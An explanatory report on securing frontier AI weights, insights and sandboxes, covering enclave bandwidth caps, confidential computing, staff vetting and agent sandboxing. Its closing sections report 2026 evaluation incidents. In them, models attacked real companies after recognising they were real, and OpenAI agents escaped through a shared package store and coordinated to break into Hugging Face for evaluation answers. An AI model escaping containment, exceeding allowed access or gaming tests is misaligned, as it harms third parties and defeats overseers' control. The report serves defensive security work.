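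A developer can also start the same calculation from the delay it wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a thief who needed a year to copy a model would gain little over what anyone could download for free. Spreading 8 trillion bits over a year gives a cap of about 0.25 megabits per second, enough for roughly 7,900 tokens a second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, about 160 copies could run continuously under that cap. This may be enough for a research department, but a popular public service needs far more.

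Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to get more work through a narrow connection. The enclave can remove the model's private reasoning before sending an answer. If nine-tenths of the tokens were reasoning, this would let ten times as many copies run under the same cap. The enclave can also combine many results into one, or the model can send out a short experiment plan for less capable models in the wider network to carry out.

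The cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs. At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could copy out a model with 100 billion parameters in about nine days, so better small models would weaken the defence. The cap also doesn't protect small secrets. Thiergart noted in 2025 that an algorithmic insight may take up only a couple of lines of code, which would cross the boundary in a fraction of a second.

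Distillation is a less obvious gap. The copying campaigns Anthropic disclosed involved about 16 million exchanges. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, the answers would total 64 gigabytes, which would take about six days to send out at 1 megabit per second.

The limit therefore suits internal use much better than serving the public at scale. In 2025, Thiergart asked whether a developer could keep offering a model's answers at all under SL5. A company that wanted both protection and customers would probably have to keep its most dangerous model for internal use and sell access to a weaker one from an ordinary data centre.

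RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower kind of facility that runs finished models (inference) but doesn't train them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts joined by data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. RAND says proven technologies are enough to build such a centre today, whereas in 2024 it thought SL5 was not yet possible. The newer claim is easier to meet because the job is much simpler. The software stays fixed and outside connections are few, so RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

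### The buildings

A cap on the network doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. The draft's rules for buildings follow ICD 705, the US standard for rooms where officials handle some of the most sensitive intelligence. Every machine with a network path to protected information must be inside a Red Zone, an area whose walls, floor and ceiling form a barrier without gaps. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and unable to open. Phones, other wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

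People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that keeps a second person from slipping in behind the first. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Motion detectors and entrance sensors raise an alarm, and guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved locked containers.

Computers also give off faint radio signals and disturb the power supply in ways that depend on the data they are processing. A spy with a sensitive receiver may be able to reconstruct some of that data. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and for the defences against it. Red Zones need equipment that smooths the power supply and radio shielding built into the structure. Machines that process the protected models also need shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels (a factor of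 10 billion in power) across a wide range of frequencies.

Thiergart and colleagues give a second reason for shielding the racks. A very capable model might learn to send messages to an outside receiver by varying its machine's emissions. This is speculative, and they haven't decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. The decision affects the budget because an enclave may contain a great many racks.

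The building rules a developer needs depend on what it wants to protect. Soundproof walls, for example, help protect insights but do little to protect weights. A developer worried only about theft of the weights could leave out some measures needed to prevent sabotage.

Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager would also approve the building, whereas officials decide whether a government facility meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. It looks like a weakness, because the approver works for the company that pays for any delay.

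### The chips

AI models run mostly on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once, the best known of which are NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). Each accelerator is controlled by a host, an ordinary computer that sends it data and instructions. Anyone who controls the host can normally read the accelerator's memory, including the weights. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by keeping data encrypted and isolated even from whoever operates the host.

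In the draft's version, protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer gives the chip a secret key that the host can't read. This key is the chip's root of trust, which every later check depends on. When the chip starts, it checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature and records what it has loaded. It then signs that record and sends it to whoever holds the key to the weights. This step, called attestation, is meant to prove that a machine is running approved hardware and code. If the record matches an approved list, the chip receives the key to the weights.

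The chip then closes part of its memory to the host and decrypts the weights there. It encrypts the results before the host can see them. When many chips work together, they check each other's identity and encrypt everything they exchange. Sensors monitor for physical tampering and may trigger the chip to erase its secrets.

Current chips provide some of this protection. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the protections in its Blackwell generation, and Thiergart and colleagues identify where commercial accelerators fall short.

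| What the draft asks of an accelerator | What current commercial chips offer |
| --- | --- |
| Its own secret identity key | Blackwell chips have one from the factory |
| Attestation that doesn't rely on the host | Blackwell's check combines a report from the chip with one from the host's processor |
| Memory isolation under the accelerator's own control | Blackwell relies on a protected area in the host's processor |
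| Encrypted links between chips | Available on Blackwell for up to eight GPUs |
| Protection of the computing cores and memory against tampering | Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for |
| A defence against harmful sequences of approved operations | No mechanism yet |

As an example of the last row, one approved operation may copy numbers from one part of the memory to another, and a second may send a result to the host. Each is harmless alone, but an attacker who controls the host could run them in sequence to copy the weights into the space for results and then send them out.

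Thiergart and colleagues point to two possible fixes. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator itself checks that operations run in an approved order. The other is for the developer to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of them, alone or combined, lets data escape. The second avoids waiting for the chipmaker but means more work for the developer's engineers.

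Attestation also has limits that better chips won't remove. It shows which program is running, but an approved program can still contain a flaw, and an attacker who found it might reach the weights while every attestation check passed. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says that its protections don't cover flaws in applications, attacks that disable a service, or networks and storage outside the protected hardware.

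An attacker who steals a chip's key can completely defeat the checks that restrict weights to approved hardware. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard, Weight Custody Manifest, for developers that send weights to machines they don't control. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions. But Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the real chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. Researchers have documented physical attacks that extract keys this way. OPAQUE's public test suite doesn't measure how well the hardware resists these attacks, because its 91 tests use artificial evidence and check only the logic of the procedure.

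These limits matter less in a guarded building, where few people can get near the chips, than in a customer's data centre. Confidential computing would there protect mainly against a compromised host, and the walls and guards would have to prevent physical tampering with the chips.

Chipmakers are still adding protections. The cloud company CoreWeave plans to offer NVIDIA's third generation of confidential computing on Rubin hardware, due in the last quarter of 2026. It would cover the host processors, the GPUs and the links between them, but CoreWeave does not claim that it meets SL5. Developers that want more protections have to ask early, because chipmakers must build security features into a design before it goes to the factory.

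In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for the weights ranked eighth. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness, because the experts preferred cheaper work such as guides and plans for handling incidents. The cost-effectiveness ranking seems sensible for a small budget, but it doesn't help with equipment that takes years to develop.

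### Rewriting and proving software

Even a perfect chip runs software that people wrote, and Nevo says that leading developers may have up to billions of lines of code. He recommends automatically rewriting this code in safer forms and mathematically proving that important parts are correct.

Rewriting C programs in Rust is mainly meant to prevent memory errors. A C program can write past the end of the space it has set aside, and an attacker may use this to make the computer run their own instructions. A Rust program normally checks for this as it runs and stops if a write would fall outside the space. Rust's compiler, which turns the program's text into something a computer can run, also rejects code that could cause certain other memory errors, such as using memory after the program has given it up. DARPA's TRACTOR project aims to translate C into Rust automatically, because translating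 most large programs by hand would take far too long.

A translated program can still be insecure in other ways. If the original lets every employee read the weights, a faithful translation will too. Programmers can also switch off some of Rust's checks, and sometimes need to when they work directly with hardware. Most of the 38 ways to steal weights on RAND's list, such as bribery and break-ins, don't depend on software flaws, and many of the flaws that the others exploit have nothing to do with memory.

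Formal verification can rule out a much wider range of errors than ordinary testing, which tries only some inputs. An engineer writes down exactly what a program must do, then uses mathematical tools to prove that it does so for every possible input. For the device that limits data leaving an enclave, the rule might be that no more than one million bits pass in any second. A proof would cover even sequences of messages that no tester would think to try.

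But the proof covers only what the engineer wrote. Suppose the rule allowed one million bits per second for each connection but didn't limit the number of connections. A thief could open 100 of them and take the trillion-parameter model in 22 hours, and the proof would still be correct. It also wouldn't cover a forgotten second cable, or a chip that didn't behave as its manual described.

Proofs also take a lot of skilled work, which is why Nevo wants DARPA to develop methods that companies without specialists can use. For now the sensible targets are small programs that guard the others, such as those that hand out decryption keys or check signatures. RAND follows this approach in its inference centres, which have few features and use formal methods for the most critical parts. Thiergart likewise argued in 2025 that SL5 would require far simpler systems, because every extra feature gives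 attackers something else to try.

Formal verification came ninth for importance in the survey by Gekker and colleagues. They disclose that one of them co-founded a company that could gain from more interest in formal verification, but the experts who took part decided the ranking.

### Cost, delay and slower research

Nobody has published a full price for the SL5 design. Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale data centres is a rough total for the whole programme, with no breakdown. The evidence on individual parts is better, but it comes mostly from people who sell or promote them.

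NVIDIA reports that its Blackwell chips run models at up to 98% of their normal speed with confidential computing switched on. At that speed, a developer would need about 2% more chips for the same output. NVIDIA explains that the protections slow the chips more when the work comes in many small pieces or moves a lot of data between the host and the GPU. The tests were of finished models answering questions, so they don't show how much the protections would slow training.

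Equipment at the network boundary is probably cheap. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the cost of devices that copy network traffic so that an inspector can check how a data centre is being used. Taps on outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and taps on traffic between machines inside it would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million at the boundary and $20 million to $150 million inside. A device that limits traffic does a different job, but these estimates suggest that it would also be a small part of the total cost. Shielded buildings and new chips are likely to cost much more.

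Time may be a tighter constraint than money. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to put its protections into effect within six months of deciding to. Six months is realistic only if the building already exists and the chips already have the right features, so a developer has to start years earlier and may pay for protection it never uses.

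The effect on research is the least certain drawback. Thiergart said in 2025 that the strict separation of information in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft allows for this by permitting city offices and fast experiments outside the enclaves.

Some work would still slow down a lot. If a researcher who studies the weights directly now tries ten small changes to a program in a day, she might manage only four if each had to wait two hours for review. A colleague who tests ideas on small models in the wider network would hardly notice. Before building anything, a developer could estimate its own slowdown by counting how many people need the weights themselves and how often they change their code.

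### Questions the draft leaves open

The hardest unsolved problem is training across several sites. A developer may want to spread out a training run because no single site has enough power or chips. The sites then have to keep exchanging updates to the model, and an update can be as large as the model itself. At 1 megabit per second, one exchange for the trillion-parameter model would take 93 days, and training normally needs updates far more often.

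The draft doesn't allow direct network connections between enclaves, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative way to train under this rule, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites work separately and exchange disks once a day. They acknowledge that the rule may make training across several sites impractical.

A faster connection would solve the problem for training but would also let a thief extract the weights faster. The decision to allow one depends on whether two or more encryptors in series can protect it against a capable state over a long distance, and the task force is asking for evidence on this. If they can't, the developer has to keep each large training run at one site, which would be simpler to guard but would give a saboteur a single target.

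Thiergart and colleagues leave open other questions that affect what a developer should buy. They haven't set a figure for the cap on outgoing data, and they don't know whether suitable accelerators will exist in time or whether an enclave needs its own building or just a room or rack. A developer could reserve space and negotiate with chipmakers now, and put off the detailed choices until there are better answers.

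No later version of the standard seems to have been published. A web copy of the text by Thiergart and colleagues, hosted outside the task force's own site, gives June 4, 2026 as its latest update but still has the version number 0.1. In that copy, the SL5 Task Force still lists training across several sites as an open question. Thiergart was scheduled to present the draft at a NIST workshop in July (2026), alongside RAND's SL3 standard and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

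The task force has moved on to trials, building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to a staff profile at MATS, an AI safety research programme. Such trials could measure how much the design slows researchers down, a figure the draft doesn't include.

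## Vetting staff and suppliers

Even an isolated network needs people to approve code, open doors and replace faulty disks, and it runs on equipment that other companies made. An attacker who recruits one of those people, or alters the equipment before delivery, doesn't have to break through the network's barriers.

### How trusted people and parts get past the barriers

An access control system can check a person's badge, password and permissions, but not his motives, so an engineer who has taken a bribe can still log in as usual. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two American examples of recruited insiders: Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, and Ana Montes, a military intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba out of conviction.

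A recruiter can coerce an employee by persuading him to do a minor favour, then telling him that it was a crime and threatening to report him unless he does more. An intelligence service can also train its own candidate before he applies for a job. He may be well qualified and have a clean record, and his behaviour never changes suddenly because he was working for the service from the start.

Attackers can tamper with equipment on its way to the buyer. According to 2015 reporting that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the NSA intercepted network devices bound for Syria's state telecommunications company, put malware on them and forwarded them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies an AI chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all its other protections, which would include attestation.

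### A theft from Google

Linwei Ding, the convicted former Google engineer mentioned earlier, joined the company in 2019. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said he planned to replicate Google's large-scale computing platform, according to Business Today (2026).

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The jury took three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The judge later threw out the espionage convictions, leaving only those for trade-secret theft, because the evidence didn't establish that Ding knew or intended his actions to benefit the Chinese government.

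On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. Either way, the penalty is small compared with what a frontier developer's secrets might be worth to a rival, so the threat of prosecution probably won't deter a well-paid thief. Ding was hired in 2019 and founded his company in 2023, so a background check at hiring could not have found it. Employers therefore have to keep checking staff after hiring them.

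### Five levels for staff

Thiergart and colleagues would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5) based on the access it gives to the protected models and critical infrastructure. The US government similarly sets the depth of its vetting by how much damage someone in the job could do, according to its *PV Basics Fact Sheet*.

| Level | Checks | Added obligations |
| --- | --- | --- |
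| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A long disclosure form and basic checks | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form and deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel; accepting dual authorisation |
| SenL-5, for custodians of the weights | The same kinds of interview | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

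The form is a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire that Americans fill in for a security clearance. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern.

Dual authorisation means two authorised people must approve a sensitive action, such as moving the weights. At least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The developer can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither can act alone.

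How well this works depends on how many people have access. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of working for an attacker, independently of the others. Among 30 people, there is a 26% chance that at least one does, but less than a 4% chance that two or more do. Among the 300 people on the imaginary developer's access list discussed earlier, the chances are 95% and 80%. In practice the risks aren't independent, because an attacker who has recruited one custodian will look for another. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that two conspirators can't count on working together.

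The same principle applies to the Red Zones, the shielded areas where two authorised people must always be present. Only SenL-5 staff can enter without an escort. Anyone else, such as a SenL-4 researcher or a visiting electrician, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs everything they do. Keeping two custodians on site for all 168 hours of the week takes more than eight full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays and escort duty.

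### What only a state can check

With an applicant's permission, a private employer in the United States can verify past jobs and qualifications, order a criminal-record report and interview referees. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy* shows how a non-government body can use such checks. It covers people who operate the key that secures the top of the internet's address system, which IANA coordinates. The policy lists relevant convictions in advance, including any for computer crime and any for perjury in the past five years. Publishing a list is fairer than relying on a manager's hunch, but criminal-record checks will probably miss a planted agent with no convictions.

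A government can also search intelligence files and ask allied services what they know about a person. Some intelligence agencies test applicants with lie detectors, which US law bars most private employers from using. Scientists doubt that lie detectors work well. Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest approximation of government clearance that is feasible for private employers, but leave open whether that is enough for SL5. In the June 2026 web copy of the draft, the SL5 Task Force says vetting at the top levels could use either a formal government partnership or the industry's own sensitivity levels. It considers the partnership stronger but says this route may need new legal authority.

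Nevo wants federal agencies to design the screening and suggests that employment law may need exceptions for it, with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Private companies own most American nuclear plants, but federal rules require them to vet anyone who will enter the protected areas unescorted. The operator checks the worker's identity, employment and credit history, arranges a psychological assessment and sends fingerprints to the FBI, which returns any criminal record. The operator then decides whether to grant access, and a worker it rejects can ask for a review. Colleagues and supervisors of those with access have to report worrying changes in behaviour.

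A similar law for AI would give developers access to official records without turning their staff into government employees. It would also bind every developer, so none could hire faster by skipping the checks. But the nuclear rules are mainly meant to prevent sabotage, and a criminal-record check wouldn't expose a spy with a clean past. Finding one would take help from the intelligence agencies. The US government offered developers some help with vetting in June 2026.

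### What vetting costs

The most predictable drawback of vetting is delay. If vetting took four months and a developer hired 300 researchers a year, about 100 of them would be waiting at any time. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access with extra safeguards, which shortens the wait but admits people before their vetting is finished.

Foreign researchers would probably wait longest. An investigator in the US can easily call a former employer in Ohio, but may get nothing useful from one in a hostile country. The task force hasn't settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens or who work in offices abroad. If developers excluded them all, they would lose some of their best researchers, and US law generally forbids rejecting applicants because of their national origin. Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty. Hanssen and Montes were both Americans who had passed government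 vetting.

Continuous monitoring also intrudes on employees' privacy. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether it is feasible under the stricter privacy laws of California and Illinois. NIST cites compelling evidence that disgruntlement or conflict with colleagues often precedes some kinds of insider crime, which supports letting investigators see personnel files. However, many honest employees also quarrel with their managers, including some whistleblowers.

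Spies are rare, so even a good detection system will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and its system flags 90% of spies and 2% of everyone else. It will flag about 40 innocent people and two spies. A flag can therefore justify a closer look, but not a dismissal. Ding's case shows how hard it is to prove motive. A jury convicted him of espionage on evidence that the judge found insufficient.

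### Checking suppliers

For suppliers, Thiergart and colleagues mostly refer developers to existing NIST guidance. The developer first lists every direct supplier, what it provides, which systems use it and how critical those systems are. It should then rank suppliers by the damage they could do rather than by how much it pays them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the breach of the American retailer Target, where attackers got in through a heating and air-conditioning contractor.

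The developer then tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. It checks that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned software. If someone has altered 100 of the 10,000 chips in a delivery, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If the attacker altered only ten, the chance falls to 26%. The tests may also miss a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal. X-rays and electrical measurements can reveal some physical changes, but probably not all.

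Using several suppliers prevents one failure from stopping all the work, but it does less to prevent theft. If the same weights run on two makes of chip, a thief can try both and needs to break into only one. Two encryptors in a row give more protection because the thief has to get through both.

Contracts are meant to extend the rules to companies the developer doesn't deal with directly. The main supplier must put the same security terms in its subcontracts, and the developer checks companies four or five steps up the chain. The developer also assigns sensitivity levels to outside engineers who work on critical parts. These terms help honest firms understand what to do, but a spy would sign them without intending to comply. The developer usually has no contract with the subcontractor, so it relies on the main supplier to enforce the terms.

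Buyers of AI accelerators have little bargaining power because they have few alternatives. NVIDIA sells most of them, and switching to another make means rewriting and retesting a lot of software. Even another brand's chips may come from the same factory, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the leading chips for both NVIDIA and rivals such as AMD. The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme approves suppliers of sensitive chips, but private companies can use it only if they have government contracts.

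Nevo proposes that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chain down to individual components and shipping routes. The government could then consider lists of trusted suppliers, a reserve of critical components and investment in domestic production. The case for publicly funding this mapping is stronger than most, because no single developer could compel so many firms to answer its questions. Mapping would also cost much less than building a factory, and would show whether a factory is worth building.

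Software needs attention sooner than hardware. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought every class of attacker could feasibly attack through software suppliers, but that weaker attackers would find it much harder to tamper with hardware. In December 2022, hackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models, with a malicious copy that took data from the machines that installed it. Developers can reduce this risk without a subsidy by keeping each component they use at a set version and reviewing every change.

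### Knowledge that people carry out

Vetting matters even more for algorithmic insights, because staff need to know them to do their work. For their July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six: former employees, drawing secrets out in conversation, reading over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights.

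Only the last of the six needs much technical skill. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers who looked at screens and desks got sensitive information in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. At a conference, a stranger can ask a researcher why her team abandoned a method, and she may answer without realising that failed experiments are secret too. Logs and limits on outgoing data can't detect or prevent this kind of leak. When she changes jobs, she also takes what she remembers with her.

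The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that few people know all of it. The study sets out five insight security levels, each matched to the same class of attacker as the corresponding level for weights. A developer first secures the weights to a suitable level and then adds measures like these:

| Insight level | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Keeping experimental models off the public internet |
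| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Formal compartments with their own access lists; screening of new staff; no personal devices |
| 4 | Encryption between compartments; strict travel rules; reporting of relationships |
| 5 | Government clearance or an equivalent; no one working across the top compartments; no remote work; on-site living quarters |

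AI tools can undo this separation. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest a secret method to someone outside the compartment, so it needs the same access limits as the person using it.

The top two levels would greatly change research, because new ideas often come from combining work in different areas. The experts mostly agreed that strict measures would improve security but be costly, and disagreed about whether the benefit was worth it. Only one of the 20 participants is listed as an expert in AI research, so the study is stronger on how spies work than on how much compartments would slow researchers down.

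Securing only the weights still protects against thieves who couldn't train a model themselves, such as criminals and terrorists. It does much less against a state that has the chips and engineers to use stolen insights. If the enclave is too hard to break into, such a state may find it cheaper to hire a former employee.

A programme meant to stop such a state should therefore pay for secure buildings, and also for the background investigations and warnings about recruitment attempts that developers can't buy. It also has to be selective about what it protects, because rivals will discover some insights independently within weeks, and keeping those secret isn't worth years of restrictions on the people who know them.

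## Sandboxing AI agents during training and testing

An employer cannot vet an AI agent the way it checks a new engineer's references, so it has to limit what the agent can reach. These limits matter most in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts practice tasks repeatedly, and in cyber evaluations, where testers measure how well a model can attack computers, usually before its release. The testers often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public version, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The sandbox then has to contain an agent that the testers have instructed to break into a computer system.

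### The layers

The model usually runs on accelerators outside the sandbox. It sends commands to the sandbox, which carries them out and returns the results. An agent that escapes the sandbox can therefore act on other people's computers without moving its weights. Cutting the link between the model and the sandbox stops the agent, but not any programs it has already started on other machines.

The innermost layer is usually a container, a set of restrictions that gives a program its own files and share of the machine. All the containers on a machine use the same kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can give an agent control of the whole machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart. Hypervisors have flaws too, but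 they usually expose much less code to an attacker than a kernel does. Running the virtual machines on physical hosts used only for tests limits the damage if the hypervisor fails, because the agent controls a computer that holds only other tests.

The remaining layers control what the machine can contact. A firewall blocks all outbound traffic except to a short list of destinations. It should run on separate equipment, since an agent that has taken over its own machine can change any rule stored there. Each run should also have its own credentials, valid only for that run and for the service it needs. If 1,000 runs share one key, a single agent may be able to alter what the other 999 receive.

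Agents still need software packages, documentation and a believable target. A simulated internet supplies copies of these on a closed network, where a separate address directory directs every name to a simulated machine.

| Layer | What it stops | What it costs | How to check it before a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Container | Ordinary commands that would affect other programs | Very little; it starts in a fraction of a second | List the files, devices and privileges it can reach |
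| Virtual machine | Most attacks on a shared kernel | More memory and a slower start | Confirm that its software is up to date, then try to get out |
| Separate physical host | A route from a failed virtual machine to other work | Machines that sit idle between tests | Search the host for other data and other network links |
| Outbound block | Contact with real systems | Agents can't fetch tools or look things up | Try to reach an outside test address, directly and through every permitted service |
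| Limited credentials | Use of a key to enter other systems | Staff time to issue and cancel keys | Search the sandbox for keys and try each one where it shouldn't work |
| Simulated internet | The need for a real connection | The most building work; gaps make the test less realistic | Look up every name in the scenario and confirm that it leads to a simulated machine |

The relative slowdown from using a virtual machine depends mostly on how long the task lasts. If the virtual machine takes two seconds longer to start than a container, it adds 7% to a 30-second training task but less than 0.1% to a one-hour evaluation. Speed therefore gives a developer some reason to prefer containers for millions of short training tasks, but little reason to use them for long cyber evaluations.

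Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out a routine for checking a sandbox. Before every evaluation, testers verify that the sandbox's only outside connection leads to the model, and they keep the key for that connection outside the sandbox. The model then examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise this test, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

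Anthropic advises testing at length whether a model can escape its sandbox. Short tests can easily miss rare escapes. If a model escapes in one attempt in 1,000, 20 trials have a 98% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one escape requires about 3,000 trials.

### An open connection at a shared evaluator

In 2026 several developers found that their models had attacked real organisations during tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for the leading laboratories. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The block on outbound connections was missing, so the models could reach real systems without having to escape the sandbox.

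Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into real systems. They affected three organisations:

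- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further in.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

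The models' written reasoning varied once there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped, but only after the break-in. A model's own restraint may reduce the damage, but these runs suggest it can't replace a closed connection.

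Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. The earliest were in April, and Anthropic began looking on July 23, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found all three incidents by the next. The two organisations it could reach hadn't detected anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a later, much larger review found four cases in total, all in evaluations that the same partner had built.

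Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It paused external cyber evaluations, moved its own high-risk ones to stronger isolation, and added a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Outside testers of its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards must now keep internet access off by default and state limits to the model as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" is still clear if someone has left the connection open. Telling the model "You do not have internet access" in that case would be false and would make real systems look simulated.

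The same fault affected other developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation, and that the developers blamed a misconfiguration involving Irregular. OpenAI's account of outside testing (2026) says Irregular told the company on July 29 that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards.

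Google's Gemini reached protected systems at three companies in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google detected this only in July and said Gemini had stopped on its own in all three cases, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular notified the affected laboratories in late July and has changed its testing processes. Google said the incidents did no harm and that it didn't consider them misalignment.

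Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the later disclosures to one scenario, whose fictional company name matched a real web address. Irregular's staff normally check for such matches but missed this one. However, Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the open connection was a wider problem than the name. Irregular now plans to recheck scenarios before each run, because someone can register a matching address after the first check.

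### A shared service with its own way out

OpenAI's sandboxes blocked direct internet access in July 2026, but their weak point was an internal store of software packages. The sandboxes could connect to the store, and the store could connect to the internet to fetch new packages. Many sandboxes used the same credential to access the store. OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls this kind of indirect connection a transitive path.

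Agents found previously unknown flaws in the store's software and got online through it. On July 9, the outbound block stopped an agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then reached the internet through the store, a route the block didn't cover.

AI agents taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, went looking for its answers. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents,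 each in its own sandbox, exchanged messages through a shared store, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In May, agents began leaving each other notes in the store, and some reached the internet. An internal team saw part of this, but the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance. On June 27, responders traced an alert to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it could continue. On July 4, heavy use by agents brought down the store. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were online again the next day. On July 20, after another alert, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

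OpenAI then removed the store from these sandboxes, required a virtual machine for every such workload and at first denied all outbound access. Its new design has one network barrier at the sandbox and a separate one for the whole cluster, and workloads can't change their own limits. Developers that still want a package store could fill it before the run and then disconnect it. Agents would lose access to anything the staff forgot to include, but this would be a fairly small loss of realism.

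The choice of tasks also made the sandbox harder to maintain. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with no legitimate way to finish a task had more reason to look for an illegitimate one. Anthropic's routine therefore also requires testers to confirm that each task has a solution.

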